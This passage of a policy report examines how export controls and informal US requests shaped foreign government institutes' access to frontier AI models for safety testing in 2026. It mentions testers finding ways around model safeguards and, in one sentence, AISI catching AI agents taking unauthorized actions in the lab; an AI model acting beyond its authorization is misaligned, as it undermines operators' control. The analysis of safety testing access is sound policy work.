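It is less clear how far AISI got in bypassing the model's safeguards. In the same debate, a member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways around them before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but neither confirmed nor denied the findings. Anthropic said in its statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Both accounts could be true if AISI found narrower weaknesses.

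AISI almost certainly lost access to both models on June 12. It is a foreign person under the EAR, and the letter did not exempt it. The Next Web reported on June 24 that the order cut AISI off in the middle of an evaluation, but named no source. The closest to official confirmation is the minister's remark that the models were "unavailable worldwide, including in the US". She spoke of AISI's testing in the past tense and did not say whether it still had access.

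AISI may have kept other access. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and some early users kept access to the Mythos preview that AISI had tested in April. It is not publicly known whether AISI was one of them.

Lutnick's letter restricted the models but did not mention test results, so AISI could still brief another government on its existing findings if its agreement with Anthropic allowed this and the findings contained no controlled technology. But it could no longer repeat a test, check Amazon's finding or try the new filter. CAISI could, since it is part of the US government. So for more than two weeks, allies that wanted a government's view of the disputed safeguards had to rely on CAISI, whose own government had imposed the ban.

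Once Fable 5 returned on July 1, AISI could use it like any other customer, but a tester needs much more access than that. It isn't clear when AISI got Mythos 5 back. On July 2, two days after Commerce lifted the controls, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models.

### Britain's request for an exemption

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story, quotes an administration official who called an exemption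 for any country "completely illogical".

These reports rest on unnamed sources. Officially, the minister in the Lords said only that Britain was "in touch with the US Government". But two newspapers got much the same answer, and Commerce never exempted Britain and eventually lifted the order for everyone, which is consistent with that answer. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* had reported that a worldwide reversal was more likely than a special deal.

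The Post describes a request covering British nationals and companies in general. Granting it would have reopened the models to millions of people, including anyone who had found the bypass. A request for AISI alone would have been much easier to grant, because the institute already had experience with both models and was helping to find their weaknesses. No report says whether Britain made that request separately.

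### ENISA's wait until September

The EU took longer to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access days later because of the order, according to Chatham House. It is unclear whether staff at ENISA, the agency affected, had started using the model by then or had only received the offer.

Chatham House wrote on July 2 that the EU would "presumably" now regain its access. The Next Web reported that ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until early September, after months of talks.

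The legal restriction therefore explains less than three weeks of the delay. No license requirement applied during the other two months, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. It isn't public whether the US government, Anthropic or the EU caused the rest of the delay. Even after an export order ends, an evaluator that needs a restricted model may have to resume negotiations before it gets access.

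### The case for the order and the case against it

The best defense of the order is that it was fast. A serious jailbreak can spread online within hours, while a new regulation takes months. Officials thought they faced a dangerous flaw in a model that anyone could use, and according to Sacks, they had already asked the company to act. A letter was the fastest legal tool they had, and they could reverse it just as fast. One member of the Lords defended the order, saying that Washington had used the legislation available and had no "hidden agenda".

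This explains the urgency better than it explains a ban on foreigners, since an American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. The order addressed the risk fully only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones and so shut everyone out. Officials may have intended that result, since City AM cites reports that they wanted the company to withdraw the models entirely and were not targeting Britain or Europe. If so, the government used export law to order a product recall, probably because it had no law for ordering one directly.

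Critics object most strongly to the lack of any published standard. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell from the order how serious a jailbreak has to be before Commerce intervenes, or what a company must do to restore access to its model. Rasser argues that the government had no trusted process for checking Amazon's claim and no milder remedy to use if the claim proved true. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts Washington's approach with the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office's powers to demand access are at least published.

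Excluding allied testers is a separate problem, and the need for speed hardly justifies it after the first few days. An independent test by AISI could have helped establish whether the flaw was as dangerous as officials feared. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders similarly argued in an open letter that the ban made it harder for them to find and fix software flaws.

Exempting AISI would also have been simple. Commerce could have added the institute to the list in the June 26 letter, or sent a similar letter in the first week. A reasonable objection is that an exemption for one ally would have brought requests from the rest of the G7. But Commerce could have kept the list very short by limiting exemptions to government institutes that had tested the models before launch.

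## Requests that US agencies test a model before foreign institutes

In September 2026, less than three months after Commerce lifted its license order on Anthropic's models, the White House reportedly delayed British access to new American models by asking developers, rather than ordering them under export law, to let US agencies test the models before AISI received them. A request for US-first review has much less legal force than a license requirement, but Anthropic seems to have followed it.

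Unlike a license requirement, which has a legal basis and penalties, US-first review has no published rule, so outsiders can't look up which models it covers, how long US agencies may take or which foreign institutes have to wait. A developer that ignored the request would apparently break no law. But developers also have no license to apply for and no formal decision to appeal, and a foreign institute that wants an exception can only lobby for one.

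Developers probably comply because they depend on the government's goodwill. The June letter showed that Commerce could take a company's best models off the market in an evening, and a developer that refused a testing request might receive a similar letter.

The White House was already influencing access informally in July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the story. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the users themselves, through their cybersecurity programs. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases, which may be literally true if it only makes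 requests.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and Fable 5.1, a version of the same model, to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated the two as the company's strongest released models at hacking. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch, and the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after release.

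American evaluators did get access to Mythos 5.1. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of hosted access and could read the model's reasoning. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. AISI's exclusion was therefore part of a wider restriction on foreign access, and Anthropic did not explain why that restriction should cover a government tester.

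AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the same time that another leading developer left the institute out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, reports AISI's findings on the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehavior.

### The September request

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

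It is unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22, two days before the Politico story. If that is right, the White House must have made the request before the launches, since holding back a model already on sale would achieve little. Stan's account mentions only "new" models, which could also mean later ones.

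It is unclear whether the request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted the restriction. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported a request. The White House could have asked privately in August, or Anthropic could have restricted the model on its own because it expected the government to object.

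A senior administration official told Politico that US-first review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That can't have been true in 2024, when AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the American institute had an agreement with Anthropic, but it could be true of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's release is consistent with it, since OpenAI could have given the model to US agencies, then to AISI, and then to the public. US-first review still allows a foreign test before release, as long as US agencies finish in time.

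### The October reversal and the tests since

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Butcher, who relays the report, says that access resumed after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, and that this access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, none of the American parties had yet responded to a request for comment.

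The US government published neither the request nor its withdrawal, so the better evidence is what AISI tested afterward.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly not |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Almost certainly |
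| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Unclear, but AISI had a version without hacking safeguards by December 1 |

The evidence for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes at launch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of the card, shows that it has a section on testing by AISI. AISI must have done that testing before the launch for Anthropic to include it. The section is in the alignment part of the card, so it doesn't establish that AISI also tested hacking or biology skills.

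AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The summary does not give the test dates, so it is unclear whether AISI's access began before the launch. AISI again had special access, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking for it.

Published results don't seem to show whether AISI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models before release. AISI's December hacking tests covered only OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other companies' models later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

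The reversal looks real, at least for Anthropic, but it may be narrower than the headlines suggested. According to the reports, developers may share models with AISI before release, but the reports don't specify whether US agencies still test them first. They also mention only Britain, so an institute in Canada or Japan that asks for an unreleased model can't tell whether the same permission applies to it.

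### The executive order and the White House Accord

Neither of the two main White House documents on frontier AI from 2026 seems to require US-first review. The June executive order, EO 14409, comes closer, because its 30-day early-access period puts the US government ahead of "trusted partners". The period applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process to measure their hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

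The Federation describes the trusted partners as critical infrastructure firms. It is much less clear whether a foreign institute such as AISI could qualify. If it could, it might have to wait up to 30 days. If not, the order's known terms would not entitle it to a model or forbid a developer from sharing one. The government has published no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation recommends that NIST write some based on what an organization does. Clear criteria would at least show a foreign institute whether it could apply.

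The secret testing framework that followed the order could contain a rule on foreign testers. Any such rule would bind a developer only to the extent that its agreement with the government is binding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, between the request and its reversal. Butcher describes it as self-regulation by AI companies. Public accounts of the Accord do not appear to mention the order of testing or sharing with allies, and nobody has reported that the Accord led to the October policy change.

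### The argument over who tests first

The administration's official gave two reasons for having US agencies review models first. The United States wants to make sure its own systems are secure before developers share a new model with partners, and the developers are American companies.

The security reason makes sense for models that are very good at hacking, because they can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, and the owners need time to fix them. Each extra user during that time adds a risk of a leak. The official didn't say why a friendly government institute would be a risk, but AISI develops its hardest hacking tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Even close allies sometimes spy on each other, and some American officials may not want an ally's intelligence service to have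 an unrestricted hacking model before American networks are ready.

But private American testers were using these models too. METR (2026) wrote up its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, the day before the Politico story. US agencies may have already finished testing that version. If they hadn't, the policy let an American nonprofit test the model while an allied government waited. That is easier to justify by the companies' nationality than by the risk of a leak.

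Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks the real issue is nationality. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web quotes him as calling the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Access was restored in October, which is evidence against the first prediction, but a few weeks is too short a period to judge what will happen over the next two years.

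Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. Speech regulation is unrelated to whether AISI can keep a model secure, but when a policy is unwritten, other disputes between the two governments can easily become part of the negotiation.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If they are right, making AISI wait means that the institute with less capacity looks for dangers first, and possibly alone. However, CAISI can draw on the National Security Agency for hacking tests, so the two governments may be closer in capacity than their institutes are.

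The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. British and American organizations run much of the same software, so Americans often need to fix the flaws that AISI finds. AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the lab in August, which was useful information for every government whose citizens use those agents, including the American government.

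Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But a British law tied to sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organizations. To require testing, Britain would have needed legal power over companies abroad, and the US government could still have opposed its use.

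### Two weeks late, on release day, or never

How much an evaluator loses from a delay depends mainly on how long before the launch the developer starts to share the model.

Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, show how much two weeks can matter in pre-release testing. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 22 days before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6 and, after hearing of the problem, supplied one that refused every such request.

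If SecureBio had started two weeks later, on November 9, and each step had taken the same time, it would have reported the problem on November 13. OpenAI would have had a fix around November 20, three days after the model went on sale. To avoid releasing the model with the weakness, OpenAI would have had to work faster or postpone the launch. The public would still have had some protection, because versions with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout, but one layer of those safeguards would have been much weaker than OpenAI intended.

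For some other launches, a two-week wait for US agencies to finish would use up all of a foreign institute's testing time if the developer didn't move the launch date. METR had ten business days, or two calendar weeks, with Mythos 5.1, and AISI had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Mythos 5.2, however, METR recorded its observations 47 days before the launch, so a foreign institute that started two weeks after that would still have had more than a month.

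An institute that gets access on release day is too late to get a flaw fixed before the public has the model or to warn its own government in advance, but it can still measure what the model can do. AISI's December tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Those results are just as valid after release, and they help network owners decide how quickly to improve their defenses. But AISI published them nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so anyone who relied on the public report learned of the risk late.

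If the institute never gets access, what it loses depends on which models it can buy. AISI could have used Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, from its first day on sale. That would be enough to study ordinary behavior or try to break the safeguards, but much less useful for measuring hacking and biology skills, which Fable 5.1's extra safeguards would partly hide.

Other evaluators' results would fill only part of the gap. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 covered the model's ability to do AI research and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For hacking and biology, AISI would have had to rely on Anthropic's own tests or ask CAISI, which might not be allowed to answer.

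A long enough delay has almost the same effect as a refusal. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after 69 days. If AISI had received Mythos 5.1 only at the end of that period, it could have compared the two models, but its findings would have come too late to affect how Anthropic released either one.

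## Chinese, British and European controls on sending AI technology abroad

American restrictions have mattered most so far because most leading developers are American, but other governments can also stop AI technology from leaving their countries. Britain and the EU have long required licenses to send certain technology abroad, even by email. China proposed controls on AI models in October 2026. Its draft would restrict copies of the largest models but not ordinary hosted access, whereas the U.S. Commerce Department's June order mainly banned hosted access.

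### China's draft list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as one of three main Chinese lists of controlled exports. The other two cover dual-use items (civilian items with possible military uses).

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex item by item, gives three conditions for large models. A model that meets any one of them would need an export license:

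- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on major public evaluations at the time of export.

The first threshold matches the one in the American control on weights that BIS repealed in November. The ranking condition is new and hard to apply to an unreleased model, which has no public scores. The computing and parameter thresholds would probably matter more for early testing.

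The draft also covers know-how. Companies would need a license to export the technology behind advanced agents, AI chip designs and computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips, as well as technology for finding software flaws with AI. The draft would ban some exports outright, including technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and models trained on China's "core data" (its most sensitive legal category of data) and offered as a service.

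Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. New open-source releases need a license, but the ministry promised in its published answers to reporters (2026) to issue automatic licenses for them, which companies should get almost as soon as they apply.

In the same answers, the ministry addresses whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it, which American lawyers still dispute. Its test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Using a restricted model through a programming interface, a website or an app doesn't count as an export of the model. Installing it on computers abroad does, although a company that installs it on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license.

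Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. This part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue is in force. It covers cases where a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Each company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. If it is, the company must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

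Registration is not a license and seems to be quick. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said on October 22 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

Public comment on the draft closed on November 15. There was no public sign by early December of a final version from the ministries, so the registration duty still seems to be the only part in force.

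Foreign testers don't seem to be the draft's main target. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) links the draft to Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developers moved the company to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell it to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration duty fits this explanation because it focuses on sales, licensing and changes of control. But a developer that gives a foreign institute a copy of its model to test would also be licensing technology for use abroad.

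### Asking a Chinese developer for a model

Suppose AISI wants to test ERNIE 5.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that Rong lists among those with more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu has not published the weights, so the exemption for public technology wouldn't apply.

Baidu could give AISI hosted access without an export license for the model. The ministry's answers do not distinguish between released and unreleased models, so this should also be true of a new version before its launch.

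If AISI wanted the weights on its own computers, Baidu would only have to register for now, but it would need a license once the draft became final. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to approve an application in principle and another 15 to approve the signed contract. Baidu could not begin substantive negotiations until it had the first approval. The two reviews could take nine weeks, longer than many testers have with a model before its release.

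A faster route may be available, because the ministry promises automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. A test that Baidu and AISI designed together might qualify as joint research, but an independent inspection by AISI probably wouldn't.

Release dates matter much more under the Chinese draft than under American export law. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Domestic Open-Source Models Reach New Heights* (2026). If the draft had been in force when Moonshot launched the model, the company would have needed a license to send a foreign institute a copy before publishing the weights. After publication, the institute could have downloaded a copy freely. A license could achieve little by then, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026)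 notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The exemption for hosted access has limits that matter to testers:

- It covers models on the restricted list, not those whose export the draft would ban. A foreign institute therefore might not be able to test a model trained on core data even through a website.
- It refers to ordinary ways of using a model. White-box access, or permission to retrain the model, reveals more of the underlying technology and might count as a transfer.
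- Hacking tests could produce banned technology. The ministry says that products made with listed technology are outside the controls, which might cover a single piece of malware that a model wrote. A method for getting the model to write and mutate malware reliably is closer to what the draft would ban.

China could also restrict hosted access under its Export Control Law. *AI Companies Going Global (Part 3)*, a paper from the law firm Han Kun (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), explains that this law operates alongside the catalogue. The law lets the government require a license for unlisted goods, technology or services by notifying the exporter of a national security risk. Because it covers services, Beijing could probably use it to cut off one foreign institute's access, much as Commerce did with its letter to Anthropic.

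China's Data Security Law could also make it harder for the EU AI Office to get access from a Chinese developer. The law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. A developer could argue that the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body because it enforces the AI Act.

An international body's chances of getting Chinese AI technology might depend on whether China supports the body. The ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. Testing isn't listed, but it could count as technology sharing. The ministry makes no similar promise to the International Network, which China has not joined.

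Some Chinese test results reach foreign evaluators through publication. In July 2025, for example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a report in English on dangerous capabilities in Chinese and American models. There appears to be no public agreement for a Chinese body to send unpublished results to a foreign institute.

### British and European dual-use rules

British and EU export rules can affect developers as well as institutes, since Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris. The two systems are similar because Britain kept an older version of the EU's regulation after leaving the union. The EU's current version is Regulation 2021/821. Both systems require a license to export dual-use items on a control list.

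Emailing controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is describing it in detail over the phone. The definition also includes "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people outside the territory, so a developer in Paris that put controlled weights on a server for a foreign institute to download would be exporting them.

It is less clear whether hosted access makes a model available in this sense, because the user never receives a copy and legislators wrote the phrase long before today's chatbots. But "making available" sounds broader than "release" in the American rules, so a European government that wanted to require licences for hosted access would probably have a somewhat better argument than Commerce did.

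For now the question has little practical effect, because neither control list appears to cover model weights. The closest entries cover software specially designed to create or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. A general-purpose model isn't specially designed for this, even if it is very good at hacking. A version retrained specifically to carry out attacks would be closer to meeting that description.

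Governments can still control unlisted items through catch-all rules. An exporter needs a license if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows about such a use must contact the authorities itself.

This rule resembles an is-informed letter but is narrower. If Britain learned that a customer wanted Google DeepMind's weights for a biological weapons program, it could require a license even though weights aren't on the control list. Britain would find it much harder to use the rule against CAISI, which wants a model in order to measure the danger. Article 9 of the EU regulation, however, also lets a member state control unlisted items on grounds of public security, which could provide a legal basis for broader controls on models.

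EU rules cover technical assistance as well as files. This includes advice, training and support with testing, whether in person or online. A provider may need a license to give such help with listed items if it relates to one of the uses in the catch-all rule. Joint testing between friendly institutes would rarely meet that condition. Britain has its own controls on assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

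British and EU rules would be easier than American ones for international bodies with staff from many countries. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Kenyan scientist who lives in Brussels and works for a testing agency there would not normally need separate permission to read a controlled report. The EU's assistance rules cover help given to visitors who live outside the EU, but they depend on residence, not nationality. Most listed items can move between EU countries without a license.

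Both systems have a general authorization that covers exports of most listed items to close partners, so exporters don't have to apply for an individual license each time. Both authorizations cover the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, among others, but not South Korea, Singapore or Kenya, which are all members of the International Network. Exporters to those three countries may need another general license or an individual one.

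The British and EU control lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on controlling exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. There is no public sign that its members have agreed any control on AI models. They would probably struggle to do so, because they decide by consensus and Russia is a member. China is not a member, so an agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Britain and the EU can add controls without Wassenaar, as both did for quantum computers.

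### The five transfers under Chinese and European rules

The table assumes that China adopts its draft unchanged, that the recipient is a government institute in a friendly country, and that no authority has issued a special notice.

| Transfer | From China | From Britain or the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | License if the model meets a threshold and its weights are not public | Probably no license |
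| Hosted access to a released model | No license if the model is on the restricted list | Probably no license |
| Hosted access to an unreleased or safeguard-reduced version | Probably no license for ordinary prompting, but unclear for deeper access | Probably no license |
| Test materials | Usually free to share, but some attack methods could need a license or fall under a ban | License or general authorization if they contain listed technology, such as methods for developing intrusion software |
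| Written results | Scores are probably free to share, but detailed methods may not be | Scores are free to share, but detailed methods could need a license or general authorization |

The rules differ most on model weights. The Chinese draft would restrict them based on a model's size or ranking, while the British and EU rules would normally do so only if someone intended a dangerous use. A foreign institute could therefore face a licensing delay in getting the weights of an unpublished Chinese model, even if nobody suspected the institute of wrongdoing.

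### When two countries' rules apply to one transcript

An institute can also hold material that two countries control. British law applies when AISI sends controlled technology out of Britain, whoever created it. If the material came from the United States, American reexport rules may also apply, in which case AISI has to comply with both.

Suppose AISI tests a model hosted on American servers, and the model develops a new way to break into industrial control systems. AISI wants to send the transcript to Singapore's institute, which plans to test another model for the same ability. The transcript has enough detail on how to build the attack to count as listed technology. The developer has agreed to the transfer, and neither government has classified the transcript.

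Because the attack came from an American server, AISI would be safest treating the transcript as subject to the EAR. Sending the transcript to Singapore would then be a reexport. The EAR's license exception for certain cybersecurity items would probably cover this transfer, as long as AISI had no reason to think anyone would use the attack on systems without permission.

AISI would then check British law, which treats the same email as an export. The British list has a similar entry for intrusion software technology, and its exception for reporting flaws probably wouldn't cover this transfer either. Britain's general authorization for close partners does not include Singapore, so AISI would have to find another general license that fits or apply for an individual one.

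The transfer would have to satisfy the EAR and British controls separately, so a British application could delay it even if the American exception allowed it immediately. Britain aims to decide 70% of individual applications within 20 working days.

AISI may not need a British license for its own transfers because it is part of a government department, and British statutes normally bind the government only by express words or clear implication. A private British laboratory with the same transcript could not make this argument, and neither of them could make it under American law.

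The same transfer to Japan would be simpler, since Britain's general authorization covers Japan and the American exception would probably apply too. But if BIS notified AISI that it needed a license to pass on material from the model, AISI would have to wait for that license before sending the transcript to Japan, even though British law already allows it.

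## What an international agency relying on national institutes could receive

Several people have proposed an international agency for AI, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested in May 2026 building one by connecting CAISI with other countries' institutes. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also leave most testing to the national institutes. Such an agency would learn about unreleased models mainly through the institutes, so restrictions on them would also limit what it could learn.

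### The three permissions

The argument that such an agency would learn very little has four steps.

1. The agency has no access to models of its own.
2. It therefore learns only what a national institute may pass on.
3. An institute may pass on only what the developer consents to, export law permits and the institute's government does not oppose.
4. So the agency receives at most the items that have all three permissions, and the loss of any one permission can cut it off.

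In terms of sets, let H be everything the institute holds after testing a model, such as logins, documents, transcripts and scores. Let D be the part of H that the developer agrees to share, E the part that export law lets the institute send, and G the part that the government does not oppose sharing. The agency can receive at most

R = D ∩ E ∩ G,

which means the items that are in D, E and G at once. R can't be larger than the smallest of the three, and if one of them is empty, so is R. Classified results are outside G. R is an upper limit because an institute may also keep things back for its own reasons, for example to stop its test questions from leaking.

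The three permissions sometimes come from only two parties. An American institute's own government both writes the export rules and raises the objections, so only that government and the developer have a veto. When AISI tests an American model, the British government, the US government and the developer each have a veto.

An agency that works with several institutes would receive whatever any of them can send, so it might get something from AISI that CAISI has to withhold. The benefit is limited because the same developer decides what both institutes may share. AISI would also have nothing to pass on if the US government asked the developer not to give it the model at all, as reportedly happened in September 2026.

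### An invented example

Suppose an American institute has tested an unreleased American model, and an agency in Geneva asks for ten items from the evaluation. The answers in this table are invented, but the export column follows the rules as of December 2026, with no is-informed letter in force.

| Item | Developer consents? | Export law permits? | Government does not oppose? | Agency gets it? |
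|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login to a version without safeguards | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Developer's documents on its filters | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Transcripts of hacking tests | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Transcripts of ordinary programming tests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Jailbreak prompts that worked | No | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Technical annex on building one attack | Yes | Not without a license | Yes | No |
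| 7. The institute's private test questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 8. Scores by subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Description of the test methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Overall conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer would share five items, export law would permit eight, and the government would accept six, but the agency could receive only the three items that all of them allow. A more cautious developer might withhold the scores until launch, which would leave two items before then.

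The agency gets the institute's statements about the model, but nothing that would let it repeat a test or read what the model wrote. Real permissions would differ, but this pattern would probably be common because the items most useful for checking a result also tend to reveal company secrets or help attackers.

For the same reason, removing only one restriction would release only some of the withheld items. If the government dropped its objections, the agency would gain only the private test questions. A license alone would add only the technical annex. Full consent from the developer alone would add the documents on filters and the programming transcripts. The login, the hacking transcripts and the jailbreak prompts would remain unavailable in all three cases because at least two restrictions apply to each.

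### How reviews in sequence cause delay

Permission can also come too late. Suppose the institute gets the model 30 days before its release, the longest early-access period in the June executive order. Testing takes two weeks, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and writing the report takes five more days. The developer then uses the full 30-day review in NIST's consortium contract, which may not apply to agreements on frontier models. The times for the export check and government clearance are guesses.

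| Step | Length | Finished, if reviews happen in sequence | Finished, if reviews start together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 14 days | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Report | 5 days | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| *Model goes on sale* | | *Day 30* | *Day 30* |
| Developer's review | 30 days | Day 49 | Day 49 |
| Export check | 10 days | Day 59 | Day 29 |
| Government clearance | 14 days | Day 73 | Day 33 |
| **Agency receives the report** | | **Day 73** | **Day 49** |

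When the reviews are done one after another, the agency receives the report 43 days after the model's public release. If a new version replaced the model as quickly as Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1, the report would then describe the latest version for 26 days.

Starting the reviews at the same time saves 24 days, but the report still arrives 19 days after the launch. To deliver it before the launch, the institute would need every review to finish within 11 days. That seems possible for a one-page warning but ambitious for a technical report that lawyers and security officials have to read line by line.

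### Direct access for the agency

The argument's weakest assumption may be that the agency has no access of its own. An agency can sign agreements directly with developers. ENISA negotiated access to Mythos 5 without any legal power to demand it, and METR regularly tests unreleased models.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. Its international body could require tests of new models, which the body's own officials would run at its facilities or in monitored data centers. Governments might then receive a summary, but they would get access to another country's model only if the owner agreed. The agency would therefore know more than most of its members, the reverse of what Lehane and Belfield have in mind.

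An agency with direct access no longer needs the institute, but it still needs the three permissions. The developer has to agree unless a treaty compels it, the agency is still a foreign person under American export law, and the US government can still object. In ENISA's case, for example, the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it.

Even a legal right to inspect does not guarantee entry. Iran has accepted IAEA safeguards, but *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the country has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium since the bombing.

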